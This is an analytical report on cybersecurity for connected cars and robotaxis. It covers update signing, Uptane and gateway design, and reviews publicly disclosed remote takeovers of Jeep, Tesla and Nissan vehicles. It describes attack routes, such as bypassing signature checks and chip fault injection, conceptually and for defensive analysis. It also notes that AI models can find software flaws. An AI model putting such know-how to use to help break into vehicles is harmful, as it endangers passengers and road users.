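A connected car has more than 100 electronic control units, according to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025). These are small computers that each handle a job such as braking, steering or locking the doors. The modem, entertainment system, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and link to phone apps are on the connected side of the car. The steering and braking computers are on the driving side, and the gateway is between the two.

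The gateway matters because the driving computers in most cars share a wire and accept one another's messages. On the usual type of network, the CAN bus, a message carries a label for its subject, such as wheel speed, but nothing that identifies its sender, so any computer on the wire can send any message. *An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard* rates a gateway between the internet and these computers as much safer than a direct connection.

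In an ordinary car, nothing on the connected side has a legitimate reason to steer, so the gateway can block every steering message that comes from there. In a driverless vehicle, the ADS needs access to both sides, because it receives advice, destinations and maps through the modem and sends commands to the steering and brakes. An intruder who takes over the ADS does not have to get a steering command past the gateway, because the ADS is already allowed to send one.

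An intruder may start outside the vehicle. *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication* (Aledhari, Razzak and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report in which servers, keyless entry and mobile apps were the most common ways in, and at least 80% of attacks were remote. Those figures count attempts by route and do not show that any attempt reached the steering. But a gateway cannot distinguish a genuine message from one that an intruder sends through the company's server.

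### What each barrier can and cannot stop

**Message filtering.** The gateway keeps a list of which kinds of message may pass, in which direction and how often. A request to unlock the doors may go through, but a braking command from the entertainment system is blocked. The filter cannot detect a false message of a permitted kind, and anyone who can replace the gateway's software can rewrite the list. Researchers reached a Tesla's brakes from 12 miles away in 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control*, so this kind of barrier should be tested before anyone relies on it.

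**Authenticated onboard messages.** The sending computer adds a short code calculated from the message, a counter and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. A computer without the key cannot forge a command, and the counter lets the receiver detect a replayed one. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) explains how carmakers protect such keys in a hardware security module, an isolated part of the chip that uses keys on request but does not release them. An intruder who has taken over the ADS's main processor therefore can't copy its key, but may be able to get false commands authenticated, because the module authenticates commands at that processor's request.

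Some onboard traffic lacks this protection. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes weaknesses in SOME/IP, a protocol that lets onboard computers find and use one another's services. An attacker on the network can pose as the provider of a service and announce that the service has ended, which cuts off the computer relying on it. In a driverless vehicle, that could deprive the ADS of information it needs and force a stop.

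**Secure start-up** checks a computer's software each time it switches on. The computer first runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. That program checks the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after it, until the whole system is running. If someone has altered the stored software, a signature check fails. But the checks cover only what the computer loads. An intruder who exploits a bug in running software can control it until the next restart, and genuine software passes the checks every time even if it has a bug.

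Medam and Bruce advise designers to expect such bugs over a vehicle's life of 15 years or more, and to consider it realistic that a remote intruder will run code on at least one onboard computer. They also list ways around the security module. Disturbing a chip's power supply while it verifies a signature may make the chip skip the check, but this requires physical access and so does not scale to a fleet. A bug in the module's own software is worse, because every check relies on that software.

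If the entertainment system and the ADS run on different chips, an intruder in one cannot read or change the other's memory. But carmakers are moving jobs from many small computers onto a few powerful ones. Medam and Bruce warn that one controller may end up responsible for several safety-critical systems, so that barriers inside a single chip have to provide the isolation that separate computers once did. Even fully separate processors have to exchange messages, and the content of those messages can do harm.

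**One-way links.** A designer can build a connection with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no circuit for the return direction. The driving computers could report speed and faults to the modem over such a link, and an intruder in the modem could not send anything back over it. This guarantee is the firmest of the five because it doesn't depend on any program being correct. One-way links can't be used everywhere in a supported fleet, though, because a vehicle that asks for help with cones at a roadworks site must be able to receive the reply. A sensible compromise would use one-way links for status reports and leave a single narrow channel into the ADS, so that an examiner has only one entrance to study.

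### What has to come in

The more useful question is what that channel carries. A driverless taxi takes in at least five kinds of data.

| What enters | What a false version could do | Could the vehicle manage without receiving it by radio? |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Send the vehicle to the wrong place | No, if it is to work as a taxi |
| Live advice | Prompt a wrong manoeuvre that passes the onboard check | Yes, if stuck vehicles wait for field staff |
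| Maps | Make a closed road look open, or raise a speed limit | Partly, with a daily load at the depot |
| Settings, such as speed caps and service areas | Loosen the safety envelope | Yes, with loading at the depot |
| Driving software, including neural networks | Produce any behaviour the hardware allows | Yes, with loading at the depot |

Moravy's written testimony for the same hearing is hard to reconcile with a sealed layer. It describes a neural network that Tesla improves continuously through over-the-air updates. The network does the driving, so updates from outside the car reach the part that decides where to steer.

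Moravy may have meant a lower layer, the controllers that physically turn the wheels and apply the brakes. If Tesla never updated those, the steering controller could block a sharp turn at motorway speed, and nothing sent by radio could lift that limit. This would be worthwhile protection, but the controller would still carry out ordinary commands from the ADS, and dangerous driving mostly consists of ordinary commands. Passing a stopped school bus at 25 mph or running a red light takes no unusual steering or braking.

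The power to update the ADS therefore amounts to control of the vehicle. Someone who replaces the software decides what every car will do from then on, including whose signature it will accept on the next update, whereas a remote driver controls only what one car does now. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) lists remote control of the vehicle among the consequences of an insecure update system, and says carmakers and their suppliers still have difficulty building a secure one.

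The ability to update a car's driving software includes the ability to drive the car remotely, because a hostile release could add a function that accepts live commands, or one that acts at a chosen time and place. A company could fairly say that its engineers do not take control of a car through ordinary releases, since they set and test the rules in advance and cannot react to what a particular car meets on the road. Working in advance also means that an attack through an update takes hours or days, whereas one through a stolen remote-driving session takes seconds.

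Robotaxi companies could stop sending driving software by radio and install it by cable at the depots where their cars already return to charge and be cleaned. If a technician needed 15 minutes per car, updating a fleet of 3,000 would take 750 hours of work, or 15 hours for a team of 50. An intruder on the company's servers could then no longer change the driving software across a moving fleet overnight. However, fixing a dangerous fault would take longer, and the company would have to secure the depots. A corrupt release could still reach the cars, because the files would come from the same engineers and build computers.

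### One update, from desk to road

Take a company that wants to change how its cars treat a stopped school bus.

Engineers change the code or train the neural network on new examples, and colleagues review the change. A build system then turns the result into an image, the single file that the vehicle will run. Unlike the code, the image is not practical for people to read. The company tests the image in simulation and on the road. Waymo, for example, told Senator Markey that in every release cycle it validates that the automated driving system performs as designed.

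The signing system then calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and encodes it with a private key. The vehicle holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one, so a thief who takes a car apart does not get the signing key. According to Medam and Bruce, the signature usually also covers a note with the version number and the computer the software is meant for, and the carmaker's root key authorises the lesser keys that sign individual releases. They warn that an intruder with a stolen signing key could send malicious software to a large part of the fleet. The software's signature would be valid, so it would pass every check on the vehicle.

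Companies normally release an update in stages, first to a few cars and then to the rest. Waymo's figures from February 2026 work out at about 190 miles per car per day. If 30 cars out of 3,000 got the new software first, they would cover about 5,700 miles in a day. A fault that occurred on average every 1,000 miles would probably appear five or six times. One that occurred every 100,000 miles would have only about a 6% chance of appearing that day, and about 33% in a week. Staged release can catch mistakes and careless sabotage, but not a hostile function set to activate on a date after the whole fleet has the update.

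The vehicle downloads the file into spare storage, verifies its signature and installs the software at the next restart, when secure start-up checks it again. The second check guards against someone swapping the file after the first. Medam and Bruce list vulnerability to such a swap among the common failures, along with using one signing key for several product lines and leaving engineers' test connections open on finished cars.

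The vehicle must also refuse old software, because an earlier release still has a valid signature and may contain a security flaw that the company has since fixed. Cars therefore keep a version counter in protected memory and reject any release with a lower number. This slows recovery from a bad release, because the company can't just send back the previous version. It has to give the old code a new, higher number and sign it again, which is harder to do urgently outside working hours if the signing keys are locked away for security.

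### Two people, two keys

According to Tesla North's *Tesla to Senate*, Moravy said "two people must sign off with individual keys" before Tesla approves firmware for its cars. Suppose each key holder has, in any year, a 1% chance of being compromised through theft, bribery or threats, and a separate 1% chance of losing the key.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an intruder can sign | Chance that the company cannot |
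|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two keys | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two signing keys instead of one cuts the risk of a forged update by a factor of 100 but doubles the chance that the company cannot sign an urgent fix. Adding a third key and accepting any two nearly eliminates that increase.

The calculation assumes that the risks of each key holder being compromised are independent. If they work in the same office and use the same type of laptop, an attacker who compromises one may well compromise the other. If the second holder has a 20% chance of being compromised once the first has been, the risk of both being compromised rises from 0.01% to 0.2%.

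The build system is a bigger problem, because both people sign the file it produces. Each sees a matching fingerprint and a correct test report even if the file contains something that is not in the reviewed code. If there is a 0.5% chance that an intruder has corrupted the build system, the total risk is about 1.5% with one signer and 0.51% with two. A third compulsory signer would lower it only to 0.50%, which is too little to justify the extra step.

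It is better to have the second person rebuild the file on separate equipment. If the two fingerprints match, an intruder would have had to corrupt both build systems to alter the file undetected. This works for conventional code if the company has made sure that identical source code produces identical files. It works less well for neural networks, because two training runs rarely give exactly the same result. The second person can confirm that the file contains the network the company tested, but can't easily confirm that nobody tampered with the training data.

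The two-person rule gives more protection if the car itself checks for two signatures, because an intruder then needs both keys. If a Tesla server instead collects two approvals and signs with a single key, an intruder who reaches that key can skip the approvals. Moravy's description fits either arrangement. Tesla's letter to Markey does not describe how the company signs updates, and neither do the other six letters, since Markey's questions concerned remote assistance. It is also unclear whether "firmware" includes maps, settings and new versions of the neural network.

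Even in its best form, the rule restrains individual employees and intruders. It does not restrain Tesla, which can instruct both people to sign.

### Dividing the power between servers

Uptane, an open standard for updating software in road vehicles, is designed on the assumption that an intruder will eventually get into one of the maker's servers. It splits the work between two servers. The image repository holds the software files and a signed list of their names, sizes and fingerprints. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that its keys can stay offline because people run the repository and add to it fairly rarely. The director repository decides which vehicle should install which file. It has to answer vehicles automatically, so its keys are online and easier to steal.

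The vehicle first sends the director a signed list of the software it is running. The director looks the vehicle up in a database and returns signed instructions for its onboard computers. The vehicle's main update computer then fetches the image repository's list and compares it with those instructions. It refuses the update if the fingerprints differ, if too few key holders have signed, if either document has expired or if a version number has gone down.

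An intruder who controls only the director can choose among files that the maker has already signed, but can't add one. The intruder might still try to give a car outdated brake software, or software for another model. Uptane recommends, but does not require, a release counter and a hardware label on each file to prevent this. An intruder who controls only the image repository can add a malicious file, but can't instruct any vehicle to install it.

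Uptane weakens this by allowing small computers that lack the power for the full comparison to check only the director's signature and rely on the main update computer for the rest. Someone who had the director's keys and control of the main update computer could then install anything on those small computers, one of which might work the brakes. For speed, carmakers can also give each onboard computer a secret key that is also stored on the maker's server. Uptane's *Best Practices* warns that if someone broke into the server holding those keys, every vehicle could need new ones.

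The standard does not cover a corrupted build system or malware inside a file the maker has signed, and refers carmakers to other tools for those threats. One of them, in-toto, keeps a signed record of each step in making software, so that an extra or missing step can be detected.

Researchers have tested Uptane unusually hard for a standard in this field, and Hagen and colleagues summarise the results. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues ran simulated attacks against Uptane on real hardware. The defences held, but some attacks became possible when the implementation left out a check. Without the check for expired lists, for example, an intruder can keep a vehicle on old software indefinitely. In 2024, Lorch and colleagues used automated reasoning tools to find all five known weaknesses and six new ones, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged. A fleet operator's report that it uses Uptane is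 therefore useful, but an auditor would still have to ask which version and which checks it uses.

Hagen and colleagues, who work at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, analysed a different framework called UniSUF. They modelled an attacker who can read, change, insert and delay any message, and used a program called ProVerif to prove that this attacker cannot learn the secret keys, pass off false software as genuine or reinstall an old version. They also argued, without a machine-checked proof, that every update eventually finishes. The ProVerif proof assumes that the vehicle already holds an honest root certificate. It covers only the design, so a programming mistake in a real car could break these guarantees.

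### The maker as an outsider

All these measures protect the maker's decisions from outside interference. A fleet operator that buys its vehicles from another company has reason to treat the maker as an outsider too, but these measures don't protect the operator from the maker.

If Hyundai can update the brake software in Motional's cars by radio, Motional's claim about outside control depends on both companies' rules for signing updates. The same question arises for Nuro, which also relies on other firms' vehicles. Tesla and Zoox build their own cars, so fewer outside companies are involved, but they still buy chips and components.

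Suppliers can hold keys too. Medam and Bruce describe an arrangement in which the chip maker controls the first program that runs at start-up, while the carmaker controls the keys for later updates. In one of Uptane's examples, the supplier of a brake controller signs its new software before the carmaker adds it to the repository. Whether extra keys make a vehicle safer depends on whether an update needs one signature or several. If four firms can each update some part of the car alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing its key to an intruder, the chance that at least one part is exposed is 3.9%. If every update needs the signatures of both supplier and carmaker, the chance that any one part is exposed is 0.01%.

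An operator that does not run the update servers has little power to refuse a release. It can disconnect the modem, but it then also loses remote assistance and security fixes. It can negotiate a veto in the contract, which helps only if the maker honours it. The Uptane standard also permits a technical veto, although it does not describe it that way. A vehicle can be set to require matching signatures from more than two repositories, so an operator could run a third and sign only the releases it accepts. The maker would have to set the vehicles up that way and leave the setting alone. The operator would be responsible for any crash or break-in that a rejected update would have prevented.

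Disabling a vehicle remotely is much easier than driving it remotely. A manufacturer could send a command to stop, install software that fails to start, or shut down a server that the vehicle needs. In 2025 the Norwegian transit company Ruter tested a Chinese-built bus and concluded that the manufacturer could, in theory, stop it remotely. Remote disabling also has legitimate uses. A company that discovers a dangerous fault should be able to take its fleet off the road within minutes, and a stolen car is worth less if the manufacturer can keep it from starting.

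The danger of a shutdown order depends on how it takes effect. "Finish the trip and park" and "stop now" both disable a car, but the second, sent to a thousand cars at rush hour, would repeat the Wuhan stoppage on a larger scale. A vehicle could be built to treat any shutdown order only as an instruction to find a safe place and stay there, just as it can be built to keep to a speed cap no matter who sends the command. That would protect the public from blocked roads, but the operator could still find 3,000 cars parked at the depot in the morning and unable to start.

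No signature scheme can stop a maker from deliberately using an update to change how its cars drive, whether by its own choice or on a government's orders, because the signatures would be genuine. Smith told senators that automated driving could give "vast power over our everyday lives to a handful of companies", or to governments whose favour those companies want. Smith also regards the companies as the drivers of their vehicles, acting through software and remote staff. On that view, an update changes how the company drives, and the promise that no outsider can take control covers only attempts to take it from the company.

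### Making releases visible

A public log could make it much harder to update vehicles secretly. Web browsers already use such logs to expose falsely issued website certificates. The carmaker would enter the fingerprint of every release in a public list that nobody can secretly edit, and the vehicle would refuse any file whose fingerprint was missing. An intruder with stolen signing keys would then have to add the malicious release's fingerprint to the list before installing it, and the company's staff could notice an entry they had not made.

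A log would also deal with special software aimed at one particular car, an attack that other measures handle badly. Uptane's director repository gives each vehicle its own instructions, and a maker under pressure could use that to send a single passenger's taxi a version that reports conversations or drives to a police station. With a log, that version would at least appear on the list, and an operator could ask why it went to only one car.

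A fingerprint does not reveal what the software does, so the log would not expose a hostile function hidden in a normal release sent to the whole fleet. Someone also has to watch the log, and an update could remove the software that makes the vehicle check it. A waiting period would help with the last problem. If vehicles installed a release only after its fingerprint had been public for 24 hours, an operator or regulator would have a day to object, including to a release that abolished the wait. Urgent safety fixes would need an exception, and an intruder would try to use it, so the exception should require more signatures than an ordinary release.

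In markets that apply UN Regulation 156, carmakers must meet its rules on managing software updates to get type approval, according to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026). None of the seven companies that answered Markey mentioned a public log of its software releases.

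## Has anyone outside ever taken control of vehicles like these?

Security researchers have remotely taken control of ordinary connected cars several times since 2011, and some of the security barriers inside today's vehicles began as fixes made after those demonstrations. There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone doing this to a robotaxi or a driverless truck.

In 2010 a team from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego killed a car's engine and interfered with its brakes by sending messages on its internal network. Carmakers at first dismissed such work because the researchers needed to be in the car, and critics said anyone with that much access could just as well cut a cable. A year later the same team reached a car's controls remotely, but it did not name the model or document the attack in detail. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation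 of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, recount this history and then show that they could remotely control a car that anyone could buy.

### The Jeep

In July 2015, Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive and Charlie Miller of Twitter took over the systems of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee from ten miles away while Wired journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it, according to ITS International's *Hackers remotely control jeep* (2015). They began with the air conditioning, entertainment system and wipers, then cut the transmission, and the Jeep slowly came to a halt. Later they disabled the brakes and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

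The researchers got in through the touchscreen unit, which had its own connection to the Sprint mobile network. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, told NHTSA that a communications port on the unit had been left open by mistake and that the unit accepted commands through it without checking who sent them. The unit was also connected to both of the Jeep's onboard networks, including the one for the brakes and steering. Only a chip inside the unit separated the mobile connection from those networks, and the researchers reprogrammed it. They could have been much further away than ten miles, because the attack worked on vulnerable vehicles anywhere in the United States. Valasek and Miller estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of these vehicles.

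The Jeep's other computers limited the damage. Most of them ignored the commands mechanics use for testing when the car was going faster than about 5 to 10 mph. CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) lists what the researchers could do at lower speeds, including killing the engine and applying or disabling the brakes. They could steer only in reverse. When the brake computer detected contradictory orders, it switched off its collision-prevention braking instead of acting on the false ones. A Toyota Prius that the pair had tested earlier acted on whichever order arrived more often.

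These limits work much like a safety envelope, and they depended on the car judging its own speed correctly. In 2016 the same researchers found a way past the speed restriction. Fiat Chrysler replied that they had not shown a new way to get into the Jeep remotely, and that its repairs would have stopped a remote version of the attack. The researchers disputed the second claim.

Fiat Chrysler had known about the open port since January 2014, when a hired tester found it. The company fixed new cars from July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models got no update until July 2015, five days before Wired published its article. Sprint then closed the port across its network, which ended the long-range threat within days without any action by owners. The software update reached cars much more slowly because owners had to install it themselves or visit a dealer. By July 2016, a year after the recall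 began, about 80% of the 1.4 million recalled vehicles had it, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) reports nearly 99% a year later. Without the network block, some 280,000 vehicles would still have been open to attack from anywhere in the country after the first year.

FCA US said it knew of no real attack, and NHTSA's inquiry supports this. The agency's summary, *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, covers 30 complaints and field reports that alleged or suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after the Wired article. Most concerned features such as the radio or the air conditioning. None involved the steering and braking effects that the researchers demonstrated, and the agency confirmed no hacking in any of them.

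### Tesla's brakes and steering

In September 2016 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, announced that it had remotely controlled an unmodified Tesla Model S, both parked and while somebody was driving. Tesla confirmed the flaws, according to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016). The team's video shows the brakes engaging on a moving car, and The Next Web's *Tesla races to issue security update after researchers hack its Model S* (2016) reports that the researchers did this from 12 miles away. Fortune (2016) reports that they also turned on the wipers and opened the boot. None of these accounts gives the car's speed.

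The attack began in the car's web browser and needed the car to join a Wi-Fi hotspot that the researchers controlled, so they could not have picked out a stranger's Tesla from 12 miles away. Tesla told reporters that the risk to its customers was "very low", according to SiliconANGLE. It patched the flaws within ten days. SC Magazine reports that Tesla also began to require its own digital signature on new firmware for components on the car's internal network, a check its cars had lacked until then. JB Straubel, Tesla's technology chief at the time, said the company had wanted to do this for a while.

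Researchers got past Tesla's code signing after about ten months. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) describes a second attack that used newly found flaws to bypass the signature check and again send commands to any of the onboard computers. *This Tesla Investor's Tech Team Just Hacked the Model X* (Shen, 2017) reports that this time the team showed it could remotely work the brakes, lights, doors and boot of a Model X. The flaws affected several Tesla models, and Tesla sent out another over-the-air repair, which most of its active cars had by the end of July. This second attack is a reason for caution when any company cites code signing as its protection against such attacks.

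Keen's later work comes closest to the situation in a driverless car because the computer it targeted, like an ADS, already had permission to steer. In 2018 the team showed that it could remotely compromise the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that, from this computer, the researchers steered a Model S with a wireless gamepad even when the driver had not switched Autopilot on. Tesla replied that security updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main flaw before Keen reported the research, and that it had never seen a customer affected.

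In another attack from the same research, stickers on the road led Autopilot to steer into the oncoming lane, without any access to the car's computers. Tesla dismissed this as unrealistic because a driver can always take the wheel or brake. That was a reasonable answer for a car with an attentive driver, but a robotaxi has nobody to take over. A robotaxi's software may be much harder to fool with stickers, but Tesla's answer is not evidence of that.

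### Tesla's server

Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* describes how Jason Hughes, who sold parts from salvaged Teslas, gained access to the company's whole fleet in early 2017. He combined several small flaws in Tesla's network to reach Mothership, the server that handles remote commands and diagnostic data for every car. A flaw in that server let him pose as any car, so he could look up any Tesla and send it commands.

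Hughes reported this on a Friday in March 2017, and Tesla's head of software security, Aaron Sigel, phoned him within minutes. Hughes asked for the identification number of the Tesla nearest to Sigel. Hughes, who was at home in North Carolina, then used Summon to move that car in California. Summon is a feature that drives an empty car a few dozen feet forward or back. Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the remaining ones within days. It paid Hughes $50,000, several times its normal maximum reward.

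Electrek's headline gives Hughes "control over the entire fleet". By its account he could have sent commands to any Tesla, but he demonstrated this by moving one car and locating another, which belonged to the reporter. He could use only the commands that the cars accepted from the server, and in 2017 the only one that moved a car was Summon. He could not have driven anyone's Tesla down a motorway, but he could have nudged a great many parked cars into walls or people.

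### "Simply no"

Outsiders have taken control of Tesla vehicles, in the ordinary meaning of the words. Keen's researchers braked a moving Model S remotely in 2016 and worked a Model X's brakes in 2017, and Hughes moved someone else's car from the other side of the country. On that meaning, Lars Moravy was wrong at the Senate hearing in February 2026 when, according to Electrek, he was asked whether anyone had been able to take over control of Tesla's vehicles and replied that "the answer is simply no".

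Electrek notes in Moravy's defense that researchers found and reported these flaws, Tesla repaired them quickly, and there is no evidence that anyone with bad intentions has controlled a Tesla on the road. Moravy also mentioned Tesla's rewards for people who report flaws, and outside experts told Electrek that the company's security has improved a great deal since 2017. If Moravy had said that no criminal is known to have taken control of a Tesla, his statement would have been consistent with the public record.

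The distinction matters because the senators wanted to know whether a takeover is possible, and good intentions don't affect the answer. Hughes got into Mothership through flaws that Tesla had not noticed. Someone else could have found them first, and an intruder who wanted to keep the access would not have told Tesla.

### Apps, dealer websites and support desks

Carmakers also let customers and dealers send commands to cars, and these services have been weak points at several companies. Security researcher Troy Hunt described how a Nissan Leaf owner in Norway noticed that the requests his phone app sent to Nissan's servers did not seem to contain anything identifying him. The servers responded anyway, so someone else could reach features of his car the same way.

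Kia and Subaru had more serious problems. In 2024 researchers used flaws in a Kia dealer website to locate, unlock and start customers' cars, and they needed only a number plate to select one. The flaws exposed millions of vehicles. A few months later a flaw in a Subaru website for employees gave similar powers over that company's connected cars. Both companies repaired the flaws before the researchers published. These website flaws gave access to any car on the service, as Hughes's did, but not to its steering or brakes, because the websites were not designed to send such commands.

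A 2019 break-in at Tesla is more relevant to remote assistance, because it went through a member of staff. Sam Curry, a security researcher, entered some text into a setting in his own Model 3 to see whether it would cause trouble anywhere in Tesla's systems. Two months later he asked Tesla to look at a cracked windscreen, and the text ran as a program on a support agent's screen, according to his account in *Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program*. The program sent him a picture of the agent's dashboard with his car's live data, including its speed of 81 mph. The dashboard also appeared to let staff send updates to cars and change their settings, although Curry inferred this from what he saw and did not try it. Tesla issued a fix about 14 hours after he reported the flaw.

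Descriptions of remote assistance mostly cover the danger of a bad message going from the console to the car, but Curry's text went from the car to the console. A remote agent's console displays data from the vehicle, and perhaps messages that riders type, and it has to treat all of that as potentially hostile.

### The Nissan Leaf

PCAutomotive, a Budapest company that tests the security of cars, showed in 2025 that it could steer a moving Nissan Leaf over the internet. The researchers got into a 2020 model through the Bluetooth function of its touchscreen system, then set up a mobile network connection so they could get back in from anywhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). *Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf's Steering Remotely* (Glon, 2025) describes a demonstration in which one researcher sat at a laptop elsewhere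 while two others rode in the car. He tracked them, recorded their conversation and played it back through the car's speakers, sounded the horn, and yanked the steering wheel. The team had practised on a test bench assembled mostly from eBay and junkyard parts.

Neither article gives the car's speed or the number of vehicles with the same flaws. The repair is also unclear, because Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures when SecurityWeek asked. PCAutomotive began reporting its findings to Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024. The official record of one of the flaws, NIST's *CVE-2025-32057* (2026), appeared in January 2026, 29 months after the first report. It classes the flaw as improper checking of a certificate. A company can therefore truthfully say that its vehicles use certificates even if they do not verify them correctly.

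### Why the silence about robotaxis proves little

Waymo says outsiders have never seized control of its cars, according to Guessing Headlights' *Tesla Told Congress No One Has Ever Taken Control of Its Cars*, and nothing public contradicts this. The closest recent case involving a driverless machine is that of a robot lawnmower. In 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris controlled Yarbo mowers in the United States from Germany and nearly ran over an editor of The Verge, a technology website, with one of them, according to the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026).

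Outsiders could buy all the products in these cases. Valasek and Miller bought a Jeep, Hughes had a yard of salvaged Teslas, and PCAutomotive shopped for second-hand Nissan parts. Nobody can buy a Waymo and spend a year studying it. Waymo also has only about 4,000 vehicles, compared with the 1.4 million that Fiat Chrysler recalled, and its cars rarely end up in a public scrapyard. Tesla has the longest list of known break-ins partly because it sells its cars to anyone and pays people who report flaws. That openness probably also makes its cars somewhat safer.

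The results of Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for previously unknown flaws, show how often outsiders succeed when they can get hold of a product. The contest's organiser, Zero Day Initiative (2024), reports that in March 2024 the French firm Synacktiv used a single flaw to take over a Tesla onboard computer and control the car's internal network, winning $200,000 and a Model 3. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive Day 1* reports that the firm had broken into a Tesla modem two months earlier. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, reports that the 2026 contest for vehicle technology paid out $1,047,000 for 76 new flaws, up from $886,000 the year before. Only five of the 30 attempts on the first day failed. Synacktiv broke into Tesla's touchscreen system through a USB connection that day, but the other targets that Childs lists were separately sold touchscreen units and chargers for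 electric cars. Their makers do not build driving systems, so these results are evidence of how easily experts find flaws but don't show whether they could easily steer a car.

Companies and researchers also tend to keep break-ins quiet for a long time, often for good reason, since the flaw has to be fixed first. Fiat Chrysler knew of its open port for 18 months before the public did. The Leaf's flaws became public after about 20 months, and Hughes's access to Tesla's server after about three years. A robotaxi company could therefore have already found an intruder and not yet told anyone.

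The lack of reported takeovers is stronger evidence against those that would be hard to hide. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an outsider has taken control of a robotaxi at some point. If the intruder had driven it into a crowd, there would be perhaps a 95% chance of hearing about it, so hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 0.6%. If the intruder had only redirected a passenger or made a car stop, the company might have blamed a fault, and perhaps one such case in five would become public. Hearing nothing would then lower the estimate only to about 8%. The complaints after the Jeep article suggest that people outside the company would be bad at telling hacking from faults. Owners blamed hackers for what were apparently ordinary faults, and it is just as easy to mistake hacking for a fault.

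### One car or the whole fleet

The cases differ most in how much extra work each additional car would have taken.

| Case | Way in | What the researchers could move | What each further car would have required | How the repair reached the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015 | Mobile network, to the touchscreen unit | Transmission while driving; brakes at low speed; steering in reverse | Little, since the cars were all reachable over one network | Network block within days; software over two years |
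| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Wi-Fi and web browser | Brakes on a moving car | Another driver using the researchers' hotspot | Over the air within ten days |
| Tesla's server, 2017 | Company network | The whole car, for a few dozen feet | The car's identification number | At the server; main flaw within hours |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Bluetooth, then mobile network | Steering on a moving car | Coming within Bluetooth range once | Not disclosed |

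An attack like the one on the Leaf would be hard to repeat across a fleet. If an intruder needed ten minutes near each vehicle, 3,000 vehicles would take 500 hours, and one suspicious technician could end the attack at any point. Some features of a robotaxi service would make it easier, though. The cars charge at shared depots, so one spot beside a fence may be in range of dozens of them. Anyone with the app can also sit alone in a car for half an hour. A flaw that requires a USB port or a Bluetooth connection in the cabin is therefore more serious in a robotaxi than in a private car, which few strangers enter.

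The Jeep hack shows that a weakness in individual cars can also be exploited across many of them if they are all reachable over the same network. Valasek and Miller's paper has a section on a vehicle worm, a program that would spread from one vehicle to the next on its own.

An attacker who breaks into the server that commands a fleet can reach every vehicle at once. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a meeting of US state governors in July 2017 that a "fleet-wide hack" was one of the company's biggest concerns, and imagined someone sending every autonomous Tesla to Rhode Island as a prank. The governors did not know that Hughes had got into Mothership four months earlier. Sending the cars to Rhode Island, or a few hundred of them to one bridge, would require only new destinations, which the onboard check does not examine.

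A server break-in is worse today than in 2017 because driverless cars accept more kinds of remote commands. In 2017, Tesla's cars accepted Summon commands. Its robotaxis now accept new destinations, nudges and, within the safety envelope, remote driving. An intruder on the server could use these too, unless the cars verify who gave each order.

Server flaws are at least quick to repair, because one correction protects every car. Tesla fixed the main flaw in Mothership in a few hours, whereas Fiat Chrysler's corrected software took two years to reach nearly all its cars. But a malicious intruder could have caused harm in the first few minutes, so for a fleet, limiting how many cars can receive an order per minute matters more than repairing flaws quickly.

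### AI and the search for flaws

Finding these flaws took a lot of skilled work. Valasek and Miller describe the Jeep paper as the culmination of three years of research, and they had earlier spent a year working out which messages controlled a Ford and a Toyota. In 2016 Fiat Chrysler played down their newest attack as expensive, slow and dependent on expert knowledge. Much of the work is reading unfamiliar code, guessing what a message does and trying it out. By 2026 AI models could do a lot of this, and they were finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

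There is little public evidence that they have done so in vehicles. Childs's results from January 2026 list teams, targets and types of flaw, but not the tools the teams used. The rise in prize money since 2025 could equally have come from more entries or different targets. AI may have helped find some of the 76 flaws, but outsiders can't tell how many.

The contest results suggest that separate teams often find the same flaws. On the last day, seven of the 13 entries relied at least partly on a flaw that another contestant had already used or that was already known. That share overstates how often this happens, because contestants who go last are bound to repeat some earlier finds. Still, a company that keeps a known flaw secret while it prepares a repair risks someone else finding it in the meantime. Fiat Chrysler kept one secret for 18 months, and two researchers working by hand found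 it in that time. The risk would be much higher with AI models doing the searching.

AI would probably help attackers first with servers, apps and dealer websites, because they can probe those without owning a vehicle. It would help less against a robotaxi's onboard software as long as outsiders cannot get a copy. If a copy leaks, or somebody pulls a computer out of a wrecked car, the software loses that protection, and it may contain flaws that years of outside testing would have exposed in an ordinary car.

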